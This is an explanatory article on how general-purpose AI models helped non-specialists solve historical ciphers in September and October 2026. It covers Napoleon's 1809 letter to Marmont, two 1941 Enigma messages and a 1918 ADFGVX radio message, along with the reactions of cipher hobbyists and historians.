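# How codebreakers and historians reacted when AI solved centuries-old ciphers

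## Who solves historical ciphers, and what did the work involve before AI?

A historical cipher is a system of secret writing that diplomats, soldiers, spies or criminals once used so that only the recipient could read a message. Archives hold thousands of such messages, and a few hobbyists and scholars work on the ones that nobody can read. In September and October 2026, non-specialists began to solve these with general-purpose AI models not built for codebreaking, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude. One of the solved messages was a military letter written on Napoleon's orders in 1809. Satoshi Tomokiyo keeps a much-used list of unsolved ciphers, and the people on its honour roll had seldom found the work easy. In *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP story that The Straits Times ran, he said he was excited but had "mixed feelings" because the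 AI seemed to have solved the ciphers so easily.

### The basic terms

A cipher disguises a message by replacing its characters, shuffling them, or both. The readable message is the plaintext, the disguised one is the ciphertext, and the key is the secret setting or table used to convert between them. For example, if the key is to replace every letter with the one three places later in the alphabet, SEND MEN becomes VHQG PHQ. Someone who intercepts the note might guess that it contains the word MEN, a kind of guess codebreakers call a crib. Comparing MEN with PHQ gives a shift of three for each letter, and reversing that shift turns VHQG into SEND, which supports the guess. Amateurs solved the first encrypted letter from the Zodiac Killer, an American serial murderer, in much the same way. They assumed that the word "kill" would appear in it, as Benedek Láng recounts in *A Typology of Pseudo-Cryptology*.

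Most clerks made their ciphers harder to break than that. From the fifteenth century they gave common letters several symbols each, so that no symbol stood out by its frequency, and they mixed in meaningless characters called nulls. They also drew up tables in which a number or sign stood for a whole word or name. A table that combines such entries with a cipher alphabet is called a nomenclator.

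Before anyone can test a guess, someone has to transcribe the cipher, turning the marks on the page into typed characters. Marino Oliveros-Blanco and colleagues point out in Desenclos and Pierrot's *Proceedings of the 9th International Conference on Historical Cryptology* (2026) that transcription mistakes carry over into the plaintext.

All these old systems, even the machine ciphers of the Second World War, differ in kind from modern encryption, which computers carry out using mathematical procedures such as RSA and AES.

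### Why some letters stay unread

Láng gives an estimate that encrypted messages make up about one percent of the handwritten material surviving in archives. Much of this encrypted material can be read without codebreaking. Ruth Selman explains in *Hidden in plain sight*, a blog post for the UK's National Archives, that clerks often wrote the plaintext between the lines of a letter when it arrived, or attached it on a separate sheet. For other letters, the archive has the diplomat's key. Messages are difficult to read when neither the plaintext nor the key survives.

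Editors and cataloguers have added to the confusion. In 1903, M. Beryl Curran published the dispatches of William Perwich, an English diplomat in Paris, and left out, without saying so, a paragraph in cipher that she could not read. DECODE, a large database of historical ciphers, labelled 28 letters from an ambassador of the Emperor Charles V as "Non-decrypted", but Tomokiyo looked at the images in September 2025 and saw the beginning of a decipherment in all but two.

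How much a lost key matters depends on the system. A solver can often recover the alphabet from the ciphertext alone, because letters recur in patterns typical of the language. But if a number stands for a name and occurs only once or twice, the solver can't tell from the ciphertext whether it means the king or the Dutch, and has to rely on the historical context.

Short texts are hard to solve for a related reason. Most symbols appear only a few times, so the common ones are harder to identify, and several different keys may each produce something that looks like language. Láng gives the example of a proposed solution to the first half of another Zodiac ciphertext, some 170 characters long with nearly 100 different symbols. Other codebreakers did not accept it because the text was too short to show that the solution was right. The same problem occurs with Enigma, the cipher machine that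 German forces used in the Second World War. Sullivan, Ostwald and Weierud (2026), in *Overview of still unbroken 1941 Messages*, listed fourteen German Army messages that they had not broken as of 27 July. Ten had fewer than 100 letters, and the shortest had 25.

### The people and their lists

The community is small, and the line between amateur and professional is loose. Tomokiyo is a 58-year-old patent engineer in Japan. "I don't presume to be a codebreaker," he wrote on his website, Cryptiana (2022), adding that most of the ciphers he had solved were simple. People nonetheless go to the site for its page "Unsolved Historical Ciphers," which collects encrypted letters that he or his correspondents have found in archives and printed sources. He posts transcriptions, asks for help and records who solved what.

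Solutions could come quickly. On 8 April 2026 Tomokiyo asked readers of Cryptiana (2026) whether they could match three unsolved letters from the correspondence of Charles V with a set of ciphers that a scholar had already reconstructed. Within a week he reported that George Lasry, a computer scientist who has written his own solving software, had solved two ciphers. Lasry had sent one of those solutions in 2023, and Tomokiyo had posted it and forgotten. In May 2022 Lasry had sent him ten solutions in one batch. Professional historians also used the list. In October 2025 Tomokiyo posted a request on Cryptiana from Angela Kreider, the editor of James Madison's papers at the University of Virginia, who wanted help with a coded letter of 1808.

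Klaus Schmeh, a German computer scientist and author, writes for a wider public. He started the blog Cipherbrain in 2013, and Tomokiyo described it on Cryptiana in 2022 as home to a "very lively community" from all over the world. Schmeh's *The Top 50 unsolved encrypted messages* ranks famous puzzles, with the Voynich Manuscript, an illustrated book in an unknown script, in first place. Lower entries include murderers' notes, a wartime carrier-pigeon message and the inscription on a sculpture outside the CIA. The text dates from about 2017 and still lists three Zodiac ciphertexts as unsolved, although David Oranchak and his collaborators presented a solution to one of them in 2020. People still choose ciphers from the list to work on. For *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher*, prinz (2026) took a German radio message of 1918 from it.

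Frode Weierud works in a narrower field, the cryptology of the Second World War, which he has studied for most of his life. He is a retired Norwegian electronics engineer who used to work at CERN, the physics laboratory in Geneva, according to *Who was Harry Welsch* (2018). He and Geoff Sullivan run a project to break original Enigma messages, hosted on his website, Crypto Cellar Research. According to CryptoCellar's *Breaking German Wehrmacht Ciphers*, they received a first selection of messages in February 2001 and broke one in March 2003. Having the original message forms spared them most of the errors of radio interception, but they had to read the operators' handwriting and introduced errors of their own in doing so. By 2017 only a few messages from the original collection of several hundred remained unbroken, most of them short, as Ostwald and Weierud (2017) report in *Modern Breaking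 of Enigma Ciphertexts*. Weierud and Sullivan put unbroken messages online for others to try, and they keep a "Codebreaker's Honours Roll".

Hobbyists and academics meet at HistoCrypt, a conference series that began in 2018. The 2026 meeting took place in Amiens in June. Its chairs, Desenclos and Pierrot, received 39 submissions, 60 percent more than the average for most earlier years, and accepted 27. The programme committee included university historians, computer scientists and "independent researchers" such as Lasry and Schmeh. Eleven of the papers dealt with AI, and only a few with unsolved ciphertexts. Researchers in the field were therefore already familiar with AI before September 2026, though much of their work with it went into specialised tools, such as those that transcribe cipher symbols from images.

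### Two human solutions

Perwich's letter shows what solving a cipher by analysis involved. He wrote it on 9 April 1670 from the court of Louis XIV to Lord Arlington, one of Charles II's secretaries of state, and the National Archives have neither a key nor a decipherment for its encrypted part. In August 2025 Selman published her transcription and invited readers to try to solve it. She thought it was probably a transposition cipher, which keeps the letters of the plaintext but changes their order, because the most common letter was e, as in ordinary English. A typical method is to write the message into a grid and shuffle the columns. Selman put the text through an online program and got "further gobbledygook". Tomokiyo tested grids of various sizes by hand, looking for one that would bring the Qs next to Us, but also failed.

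The ciphertext had eight Qs, far too many for English, and six of them were near the right-hand margin, which suggested padding. On 27 September Norbert Biermann, a professor who had worked with Lasry and Tomokiyo before, proposed that each line of the ciphertext was a single column of the grid, with a varying number of nulls at its end. Lasry ran his software on the trimmed text the next day and immediately got a promising draft. The solvers still had to move misplaced columns, correct transcription errors and supply two letters Perwich had left out, all by hand. Tomokiyo joined them to work on the code numbers.

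They were still polishing their text when Matthew Brown emailed them. He had reached substantially the same text alone, as Tomokiyo reported on Cryptiana (2025). Brown had found that the first line was padding and that only the first 21 letters of each remaining line counted. He called the cipher "not very secure" because each line contained a whole column, so a solver could write the lines side by side and rearrange them until words appeared.

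The plaintext is court gossip. French soldiers complain that the king has grown cool towards them and is wholly given up to his mistresses. Selman, in *Secret diplomatic message deciphered after 350 years*, had hoped the message would mention the secret treaty that Louis and Charles were about to conclude, but found no sign that Perwich knew of it. A few numbers remain in the text because Perwich used a separate code for people and places. Selman tentatively reads 97 as the Dutch and 96 as Louis's minister Colbert. The two solutions also differ in the last words, where Brown had the courtiers "boast of a hall" and the team had them boast of an alliance.

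Sergey Ryabov reconstructed the cipher of Charles de Danzay, French ambassador to Denmark from 1548 to 1589, from a 1578 letter in which someone had written the decipherment in the margin. He could match the symbols to the letters and rebuild the table. A paragraph in cipher from Danzay's 1574 letter to King Henry III had long been on Tomokiyo's list. Tomokiyo wrote on Cryptiana in February 2026 that this paragraph may have been too short to solve analytically, in which case more computing power would not have made the 1578 letter unnecessary.

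Tomokiyo keeps the word "solved" for work like Brown's and treats recovering a key from other documents as a separate achievement. Recovered keys have allowed people to read some letters that very good codebreakers could not. John Wallis, among the best codebreakers of the seventeenth century, apparently failed with five letters that a French minister sent to an officer in Ireland in 1690. Biermann read all five more than three centuries later because he had found the nomenclator in a French archive, according to Cipherbrain's *Norbert Biermann solves encrypted letters from the 17th century*.

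By then, both routes involved some use of computers. Lasry's solver took only a moment to solve what Tomokiyo had failed to solve by hand. But software was seldom enough on its own. Lasry, Biermann and Tomokiyo had become known in 2023 for deciphering more than fifty letters by Mary, Queen of Scots, which the French national library had held without knowing they were hers. That took search algorithms and over a year of manual work, according to Nils Kopal of the CrypTool project, which makes free codebreaking software.

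Solvers got the satisfaction of being first, sometimes by a narrow margin, as with the Perwich letter. They also got credit from Tomokiyo, who names solvers in his entries and gave Lasry's batch of ten its own article. Wider fame was rare, though the Mary letters led to a French television documentary. Weierud recalled on CryptoCellar Tales that the press attention to his Enigma work was intense and short. He got more lasting joy from the response of "fellow amateur codebreakers", some of whom started their own projects.

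Solving a cipher also produced a document that someone could read, though that person was not always the solver. When Tomokiyo posted Lasry's solutions to the Charles V letters in April 2026, he noted that they still needed attention from someone who knew Spanish.

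## How was the 1809 Napoleonic letter read?

Eugène de Beauharnais, Napoleon's stepson and viceroy of Italy, wrote the letter in March 1809 to General Auguste de Marmont, who commanded a French army in Dalmatia, on the eastern shore of the Adriatic. Carter Church, a 27-year-old AI engineer at the American cybersecurity company SentinelOne, solved the cipher in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. He had never broken a cipher before. *Breaking the Marmont Cipher, 1809* (Church, 2026) describes the solution and the war that led to the letter.

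### The letter and its contents

Austria decided on 8 February 1809 to go to war with France. Napoleon had deposed the Spanish royal family the previous spring and given their kingdom to his brother. The court in Vienna concluded that the Habsburgs would be next unless Austria attacked while his best troops were fighting in Spain. The Austrian war party emphasized the surrender of a French corps at Bailén in July 1808. Archduke Charles, the emperor's younger brother, had spent three years rebuilding the army. He had 340,000 regular soldiers and, on paper, another 240,000 men in a new militia.

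Marmont had about 13,000 men, and Austrian territory lay between them and every other French army. On 16 March Napoleon wrote from Paris to Eugène and told him to send Marmont a letter explaining where all the French and allied armies stood. Eugène was to put it in cipher and send it "par un officier intelligent", by an intelligent officer. (In The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) he became an "intelligence officer".)

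The surviving letter opens with one line of ordinary French, in which Eugène tells Marmont that he must have received his letters of the 8th, 14th and 20th of the month. Twenty-four rows of cipher follow, a mixture of two-digit numbers, letters and invented symbols. Church counts 1,300 signs of 155 kinds. He allows a little doubt about which letter this is, calling it the one Napoleon asked for "or one written to exactly that order".

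Most of the plaintext is a military briefing. Linternaute's *Une lettre militaire envoyée sur ordre de Napoléon déchiffrée après 217 ans* (2026) quotes parts of Church's French text. Eugène says he is hastening to inform Marmont of the position of the French and allied armies, then names the commanders and gives their positions and the size of their forces. He adds that the Russians, then France's allies, are marching against Austria, and that Austria is heading for ruin. According to Ryabinina (2026), in *ИИ расшифровал послание Наполеона от 1809 года*, a Russian report based on the Daily Telegraph's, Eugène also writes that Austria is under attack from all sides at once. He tells Marmont that when the order to march comes, he should not be overawed by a few troops or "un rassemblement de canailles", a gathering of rabble.

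Linternaute reads the letter as partly an attempt to reassure an isolated commander, which seems right. The quoted passages contain only good news for Marmont, and some of it had not happened yet, since Austria had not started the war when Eugène wrote.

The list of armies is not new to historians of the campaign. Readable correspondence between Napoleon and Eugène survives, and Linternaute reports that it lists the same armies in the same order, with similar figures. The plaintext does correct the letter's date. The journal that reproduced the letter had misdated it, and Tomokiyo's list had it under 1807. Church moved it to March 1809 based on Napoleon's order and other letters from the same weeks. The opening line narrows the date further by mentioning that Eugène had already written on the 20th, which puts the letter about two weeks before the Austrians invaded Bavaria.

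### What Church and the model did

About a week before writing his account, dated 18 September, Church saw a post by Carter Leffen, who is also not a cryptographer. Leffen had used Astra to read a German Army Enigma message from 1941, and the model had worked on it for about ten hours. The post led Church to Tomokiyo's list and its entry "Encoded Letter to Marshal Marmont (1807)". Tomokiyo gave the readable first line and described the type of cipher, but did not include the ciphertext. He thought the code was probably small, because one that Marmont used two years later had only about 150 entries.

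The only known reproduction of the letter is a plate in a 1969 article by Lieutenant-Colonel J. Vilcoq on ciphers under Napoleon, published in the French army journal *Revue historique des Armées*. Persée, an online archive of French academic journals, has a scan of 1,202 by 1,836 pixels, or roughly nineteen pixels for each sign.

Church gave Astra this image and one prompt, according to his X thread, which Live Science's *'A kind of Rosetta Stone'* (2026) reported. Daniel Tant, a French historian of cryptology, had already compiled a partial table for the cipher, and ARCSI, a French association of cipher reservists, had put it online. Linternaute writes that Astra found the table during its own searches. The table gave the meaning of 33 signs, all of them letters. Those signs make up 435 of the 1,300 in the letter, and Astra had to work out the other 865.

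Astra first had to transcribe the plate, because nobody had done so. It cut the image into rows and gave every visibly different mark a provisional name, which produced 1,320 marks under 175 names. Some of the names referred to the same sign written in two ways, and merging them reduced the number of names to 155. Treating two versions of one sign as different signs leaves less evidence for the meaning of each, but merging signs that really are different makes the plaintext wrong wherever one of them occurs.

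The cipher is homophonic, meaning that common letters have several signs each. Astra started with 33 values from Tant and one French word, "conséquent", which the writer had left in ordinary letters in the fourteenth row.

It then ran a search program on the remaining signs. The program gave each sign a letter, scored how closely the resulting text resembled French, changed some of the letters and scored it again. The score depended on how often groups of three, four and five letters occur in French, using samples from Hugo, Dumas and Marmont's memoirs. The program used simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts changes that lower the score, mainly early on, to avoid getting stuck with a mediocre answer. Codebreakers already knew similar searches from work such as that on the letters of Mary, Queen of Scots.

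Some signs did not fit into passages that were otherwise good French, whichever letter the program tried. Astra tested these signs as whole words, and 29 fitted, including those for *de*, *que*, *les*, *vous* and *général*. Two more stood for a double s. Tant's table had spaces for word-signs, but they were all blank.

Astra also went back to the image. When a new value for a sign improved the French in one place, Astra checked it against every other occurrence of the sign and kept it only if it worked in all of them. This check is of little use for a sign that occurs only once, and The News International reports that five signs remain ambiguous for that reason. Selman had the same problem on a larger scale with Perwich's code numbers.

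The model ran for about six hours, the figure in most of the headlines. That figure leaves out the checking and the search for the plate, which someone must have located before Church could attach it to a prompt. Church told AFP that he spent some evenings going over the result, and he then asked Tomokiyo to verify it, according to The Straits Times. He announced the solution on X on 30 September. He has published the transcription, the table of signs and a script that regenerates the plaintext, and he argues that the solution can be tested mechanically. Tomokiyo now lists the letter as solved.

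Church said he had needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period. That is believable, given how much Astra did, but he also benefited from other people's work. Vilcoq had published the plate, Persée had scanned it, Tomokiyo had told people the letter was unsolved, and Tant had supplied values for a third of the signs.

### Was it hard, or had nobody bothered?

Newspapers made two easily confused claims about the letter's history. The headline of Blick's *L'IA résout une énigme napoléonienne indéchiffrable depuis 200 ans* (2026) calls it "indéchiffrable", impossible to decipher, for 200 years. Euronews' *AI decodes 217-year-old Napoleonic letter in 6 hours* (2026) makes the milder claim that the cipher "had gone unsolved for more than two centuries", which could be true even if nobody had ever tried to read the letter.

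Even the milder version needs some qualification. Eugène wrote to Marmont in a cipher that Marmont was meant to be able to read, so in 1809 the letter was a puzzle only for someone who intercepted it. It became a puzzle for everyone else when the key was lost. The only known reproduction is the 1969 plate, so for the first 160 of the 217 years, codebreakers had no text to work on unless they found the original in an archive. They could have solved it from a published source only in the last 57 years.

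Church names one person who had tried to read the letter, Daniel Bourdeau. In the few weeks before, Bourdeau had read or partly read more than thirty ciphers from lists like Tomokiyo's, apparently also with AI models. He gave up on this one without testing a key because he couldn't find the document. He wrote in his notes, "The ciphertext is not published anywhere I can reach."

Tant's case is less clear and depends on where he got his 33 values. If he took them from other letters in the same cipher, he may never have worked on this one. If he got them from this letter, he had begun to solve it but stopped or got stuck. The News International favours the first possibility, saying that nobody had previously connected his table with the letter. Church describes the table only as one for this cipher.

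In either case, part of the letter was readable before Astra started. Mikhail Khovrichev, who teaches programming in Moscow, made this point in Shafirko's *Эксперт Ховричев объяснил, как ИИ расшифровывал послание Наполеона* (2026), where he said that a third of it had already been solved and that the model had been given a hint. The hint was certainly a useful one. But "a third of the letter" suggests eight rows of finished French, and Tant's letters were scattered through the text. With one letter in three, the English words THE RUSSIANS MARCH might look like this:

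··E··S··A··M··C·

A solver would be glad to have that much, but a historian could do nothing with it.

Some sceptics went further and said on X that the letter had been decoded years ago and was available for anyone to read, according to Bored Panda's *After Remaining Undeciphered For Over 200 Years, A Letter From Napoleon*. This is hard to reconcile with Tomokiyo's list, which had the letter as unsolved, or with the blank spaces in Tant's table. The sceptics may have been thinking of Napoleon's correspondence with Eugène, which contains much of the same information, but this is only a guess.

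Nikolai Promyslov, a historian and the rector of a Russian humanities university, attributed the long delay to the cipher's difficulty. In Mamaev's *Историк объяснил, почему шифровку Наполеона не могли прочитать 217 лет* (2026), he said that reading the letter required a particular key and that finding it took a great many attempts. This fairly describes the search that Astra ran, but it doesn't explain why nobody had run one earlier, when Lasry and others had had suitable software for years.

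Church rates the difficulty much lower. In his X thread, which Linternaute quotes in French, he wrote that the cipher was not hard in itself and that cryptographers could easily have broken it, given the time and energy. A reader's comment on Schneier's *Another Historic Cipher Falls to AI* (2026) quotes a similar line from Church's account: "A patient specialist could have done this in 1970", a year after the plate appeared. Church is not a specialist, so his opinion would not normally count for much, but it carries more weight here because he had every reason to make the cipher sound formidable.

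The letter's sign counts support him. It has 1,300 signs of 155 kinds, so each kind occurs about eight times on average, and a solver can usually check a guess in several places. AFP estimated that the letter could have taken weeks to decipher without digital tools. That is a lot of work for one letter, though less than the Mary, Queen of Scots team's effort, which had taken more than a year.

People also broke French military ciphers by hand at the time. *Le declin du chiffre sous Napoleon* (Lehning, 2020) describes the scouts of George Scovell, a British officer in the Peninsular War, who carried their own side's messages and intercepted and decrypted the enemy's. The scouts knew French, Spanish and English, and Spanish guerrillas helped them by making the roads unsafe for French couriers. Some of the smaller French ciphers were simple substitutions, with one symbol for each letter, which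 made them much easier to break than Marmont's.

After 1969 nobody had a comparable reason to read this letter. According to AFP, it lay ignored in an online academic archive. Church, who is not a historian himself, told the agency that historians have "more important problems to solve" and often leave ciphers of this sort alone. Historians may have passed over this one because they could learn where Napoleon's armies were from his correspondence, without spending weeks deciphering what Eugène had told Marmont about them.

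Hobbyists will spend weeks on a cipher for its own sake, but those who came to the letter through Tomokiyo's list found one line of French, the wrong year and no ciphertext. To get further, they had to track down the plate, transcribe 1,300 small, blurry signs, and know enough French to recognise a half-finished solution. Church said on X that this combination of tasks was the real obstacle because it called for several skills.

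Most of the delay, then, was due to neglect. The cipher was hard enough to need weeks of work, and for a long time nobody with the skills seems to have thought it worth that. This conclusion could be wrong, because codebreakers do not always publish their failures, and someone may have worked on Vilcoq's plate in the 1970s or 1980s and given up.

"What AI mostly brings is persistence," Church told AFP. That describes the six hours well, but Bourdeau seems to have had the same kind of help and still made no progress because he could not find the page.

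## Which other old ciphers did AI solve in the same months, and why then?

The Marmont letter went unread because of neglect, but people had been trying without success since 2005 to break MVUEH, the Enigma message that gave Church the idea of trying. GPT-6 Astra broke it in mid-September 2026. Within a week, solvers had also read a second Enigma message and a German radio message from 1918. By mid-October, Tomokiyo was telling AFP that people had used AI to solve most of the ciphers on his list.

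### A request for directions in July 1941

On 10 July 1941, eighteen days after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, a German radio station with the callsign 2ny sent a short message to the quartermaster of the SS division Totenkopf. The sender gave his position as Rosenow and asked for his route of march and an immediate reply by radio. His signature may read Waschbusch. The plaintext comes from *MVUEH* (2026), a website about the solution that Carter Leffen built with Astra. According to the site, the sender's side prepared the message at 12:20 and the quartermaster's station received it at 17:30, so no reply could have reached him for at least five hours.

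An Enigma machine sends each letter through rotating wheels and a plugboard. The wheels move at every keystroke, so typing the same letter twice usually gives two different results. To read a message, the recipient needs the day's key, which specifies the three wheels and their order, each wheel's ring setting, and the pairs of letters to connect on the plugboard. There are about 159 quintillion possible daily keys, according to Leffen's website. MVUEH has only 82 letters, too few for a program to tell reliably which key's output looks most like German.

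Codebreakers had a promising lead in SIPVX, the message that the quartermaster's station had logged as number 173, right after MVUEH. Alex Shovkoplyas broke SIPVX in June 2017. Its key had the same wheels in the same order as the day's other solved messages, but different ring settings and plug connections. That key did not work on MVUEH either. Weierud (2026) explains in *The MVUEH Break* that MVUEH had a third key, with a different choice of wheels as well. This was more surprising because the two messages say almost the same thing. SIPVX is twelve letters longer, mainly because the sender repeated his signature. He also misspelled *Bitte* ("please") as *Btte* in MVUEH.

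Weierud suggests two more reasons why nobody had broken MVUEH earlier. The transcription people worked from contained several errors. The machine's left-hand wheel, which moves only about once in 650 letters, also moved at the 72nd letter of this message, which made it harder to break.

Leffen asked Astra only to see whether it could break any of the unbroken messages on Weierud's website. The model picked MVUEH as the most promising. The choice was sensible because the message survives in two copies, its header is on record, and codebreakers had already solved related messages and recovered keys from the same period. Astra soon connected it with SIPVX. It tried many approaches before concentrating on a crib, the place name ROSENOW written twice. It then wrote an Enigma simulator and a software version of the Bombe, the machine that British codebreakers used during the war to find settings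 consistent with a crib. It used these programs to find the key and the plaintext.

Weierud, who confirmed the break, says that Astra did all this "entirely on its own". That is fair in that Leffen didn't choose the message, suggest the crib or supply the software. But the model could hardly have settled on Rosenow without the related plaintext that Shovkoplyas had recovered nine years earlier, and it found both messages on a site where Weierud and Sullivan had spent years organizing such material. Leffen's website acknowledges this earlier work and does not claim a first-ever breakthrough.

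Leffen is a developer at Bloomberg, according to 24 Kanal's Ukrainian report *Модель GPT-6 Astra розшифрувала секретне повідомлення Enigma через 80 років* (2026). He is easy to confuse with Carter Church of SentinelOne. Weierud's article also calls Leffen "Leffer", which is almost certainly a slip. A few days later, Weierud spelled the name "Leffen" in a comment under *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (2026), a post by the American security writer Bruce Schneier, and Leffen's X account uses the same spelling.

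Reports of how long the break took differ too. Weierud writes of two days, and Leffen's website dates the investigation to 14 and 15 September. Sciortino (2026) gives ten hours in *Un dispaccio nazista rimasto segreto per 85 anni decifrato in 10 ore*, an article in the Italian magazine Panorama. Church had given about the same figure in September after seeing Leffen's post. Both figures are probably right, since the model could have done ten hours of work over two calendar days.

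### A signature and a cruiser

The second Enigma message, FMNGI, dates from 31 July 1941 and has only 63 letters. Jack Willis, the head of a cybersecurity department, broke it on 20 September with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and wrote to Weierud the next day. Weierud reported in his comment on Schneier's blog that the MVUEH break had inspired the attempt. The crib was Hartjenstein, a signature that appears very often in the messages, with an X on either side to separate it from the surrounding words. Weierud mentions nothing else from the plaintext and doesn't say how long Claude took.

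The Czech report *GPT-6 Astra a Claude Opus 5 rozluštily dvě zprávy ze stroje Enigma* (Kurfürst, 2026) presents the two breaks as a pair, one for each company's model. Each crib was fourteen letters long. But according to *Astra та Opus пройшли тест Тюрінга* (Syzov, 2026), Willis gave Claude much more guidance than Leffen gave Astra. This makes the breaks poor evidence for which model is better at codebreaking. An expert could have given Astra just as much help, and nobody has reported what Claude would have done with FMNGI if Willis had only pointed it at Weierud's website.

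On 17 September, between the two Enigma breaks, the blogger prinz posted Astra's solution to a radio message that a German station had sent on 27 November 1918, sixteen days after the armistice. The message reports that an English cruiser has arrived at Sevastopol, in Crimea, and that an Allied squadron will follow on the 26th.

The Germans had encrypted it with a system called ADFGVX. The sender replaces each letter or digit of the message with a pair of letters chosen from those six. He then writes the pairs in rows under a keyword and copies out the columns in the alphabetical order of the keyword's letters, which separates the two halves of most pairs. Codebreakers, including Lasry, had already decoded hundreds of these messages and knew many of the keys, but more than a dozen remained unsolved.

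Astra found that the keyword was TRUPPENVERSCHIEBUNG, "troop movement", which was already in print in a book on German military ciphers by J. Rives Childs. The model's explanation for the long delay is that this key officially came into use only on 9 December 1918, twelve days after the station sent the message. If so, solving the message only required trying a published key on a message sent before that key's official start date. Nobody knows why the sender used it early.

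The logs of a British ship support the reading. They show that the cruiser HMS Canterbury reached Sevastopol on 24 November and that an Allied squadron arrived two days later, before the message went out on the 27th. The plaintext garbles the cruiser's date, with an S in place of the first digit, which the logs show should be a 2.

It is less certain that the solution to the 1918 message was new. In the post, prinz says only that the message was unsolved "to my knowledge", whereas Weierud and his colleagues keep a list of unbroken Enigma messages, which still had "Fails" beside MVUEH on 14 September. The post also doesn't give the model's running time.

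### How many solutions were there?

The AFP story in The Straits Times refers to "dozens of new solutions" and reports that some solvers used Anthropic's best models instead of OpenAI's. Tomokiyo said people had used AI to crack most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September, according to the story, which doesn't give a number.

A number would be hard to interpret anyway. One entry on the list might be a single paragraph, like the one in Danzay's letter, and another a group of letters that could all become readable once their shared cipher was solved. It is also unclear whether "cracked" means that a solver recovered the whole text. Bourdeau, who couldn't find the Marmont letter, had read only parts of some of his other ciphers.

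Even so, "most" is a remarkable share of a list that Tomokiyo had kept for years. Even counting partial solutions, Bourdeau's few weeks of work produced more than three times as many solutions as Lasry's 2022 batch.

Church was already describing Bourdeau's work on 18 September, which also suggests that the wave started a little before the middle of the month. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had produced a solution even earlier, to the 370-year-old Cyphral Distich, though critics dispute it. The number of unbroken Enigma messages was falling as well. In late July, Weierud and his colleagues had counted fourteen unbroken Army messages from 1941. According to Syzov's report of 27 September, Weierud counted seven Enigma messages still to break. Unless the two counts cover different sets of messages, others besides MVUEH and FMNGI must have been broken in between.

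### Why did it happen in autumn 2026?

AFP attributes the timing to the public getting access to much stronger general-purpose models. Anyone with a subscription could now try one on an unsolved cipher.

The people who had tried earlier models mostly agree that something had changed. In February 2026 Tomokiyo posted on Cryptiana a puzzle from a Japanese television series. The puzzle is a 36-digit number, which the solver factors into primes. The exponents give positions in the alphabet, so 5 is E and 14 is N, and the answer is ENIGMA. Tomokiyo remarked that AI had failed at "this simple task". Seven months later, AI was reading real Enigma messages. He didn't say which model had failed, though, and one failure is weak evidence about the best models of the time.

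That same month, people were still solving the harder problems. Tomokiyo had heard that running-key ciphers, which use a long passage of text as the key, were solvable, but he wasn't convinced, so he made up a challenge. Within a week, Matthew Brown, who had solved the Perwich letter alone, read well over the required twenty consecutive words. He found candidate fragments with a dictionary search and extended them by hand.

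Academic tests of general-purpose models also used relatively easy ciphers. *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI* examined how well GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o could transcribe and decipher encrypted postcards. Most of the postcards used simple substitution, which is far weaker than Enigma or the cipher of the Marmont letter.

The most direct before-and-after comparison comes from Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models. One of its staff had spent months trying to get models to solve an important unsolved cipher, but none of the leading models he tried produced a solution he could verify. He then gave the task to Claude Fable 5.1 and let it choose the cipher, telling it to avoid any that could support several plausible answers. He also encouraged it by having it read about its own successes in mathematics. It chose the Cyphral Distich and proposed a solution. Not everyone accepts that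 solution, so the earlier failures are more informative than this success, which would otherwise be strong evidence of a sudden improvement.

The historian Benjamin Breen, who had written before about what AI could and couldn't do for his field, also dates the change to the past year. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (Breen, 2026), he wrote that groups of historians working with the best models could now produce many advances in historical knowledge, and that they could not have done so as recently as 2025. He wrote this on 24 September, in a week when both OpenAI and Anthropic released new models.

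Church told AFP that the models had become more persistent. Weierud's estimate for MVUEH fits this explanation, since he thought a human researcher would have needed weeks or even months to do what Astra did in two days.

Computers have always been persistent, but earlier programs only continued the search a person had given them. This was true of Lasry's software and of the programs Weierud and Sullivan had been running against Enigma messages for more than two decades. If the transcription was wrong or the crib was in the wrong place, someone had to notice and set up another search. Astra did this part of the work too, which hobbyists could do only in the evenings. When one approach to MVUEH failed, it tried another, and it wrote new software when it needed it. When its French for the Marmont letter didn't make sense, it went back to the image.

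In *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (2026), Schneier emphasises the kind of problem, comparing codebreaking with mathematics and saying of AI, "It's good at things that involve lots of searching and testing." Clive Robinson, a regular commenter on his blog, added that there have to be simple rules for checking an answer and that the work has to divide into parts that can run at the same time. Ciphers often meet both conditions, because with enough text a wrong key usually gives nonsense, and a program can test one key without waiting for the result of another.

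Another commenter, Rontea, thought that patient, structured reasoning mattered more than brute force. The MVUEH break partly supports this. There were 159 quintillion possible keys, and according to Leffen's website, more brute force alone "was not a useful plan". To make the search manageable, Astra had to find a related message and guess which of its words would appear in the MVUEH message. Schneier's explanation still fits the next stage, when the program tested settings against the crib. It also fits the earlier stage if "searching" includes looking through a website for a message worth attacking.

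The solutions must have come so close together partly because people copied each other. Leffen's post sent Church to Tomokiyo's list, and news of the same break led Willis to try FMNGI. Before September, a person with no training in codebreaking had little reason to think that an afternoon with a chatbot would make progress on a message that had defeated specialists, but Leffen's success made it an obvious thing to try. The stronger models and the publicity arrived together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed, but the solutions would probably have come more slowly without the publicity.

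The solvers also found the problems ready for them. Breen says a historical problem suits current models if experts have already identified it, the data is digital and accessible, custom software would help and, most importantly, there is a clear way to prove an answer right or wrong. Tomokiyo, Schmeh and Weierud had been doing much of this preparation for years through their lists and transcriptions, without AI in mind.

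Some of the preparation for solving the Enigma messages was very recent. Syzov writes that the remaining messages have usually stayed unbroken because of bad transcriptions or mistakes by the original operators. A second copy of a message can help correct a bad transcription. In July 2026 Weierud announced that several collections of radio messages had been found in the German federal archives. One came from the Totenkopf division's supply command, and many of its messages were the senders' copies of ones he already had from the receiving end. He added them to his online list under the letters NF.

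Both of the messages solved in September have NF numbers. Leffen's website shows the outgoing copy of MVUEH, written faintly by hand on a squared form. According to the site, this copy differs from the published transcription at some positions. The reconstructed ciphertext relies on it. Codebreakers seem to have had both copies to compare for only about two months, although Panorama's headline contrasts Astra's ten hours with 85 years of secrecy and Weierud counts 21 years of failed attempts.

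## What did codebreakers and historians welcome?

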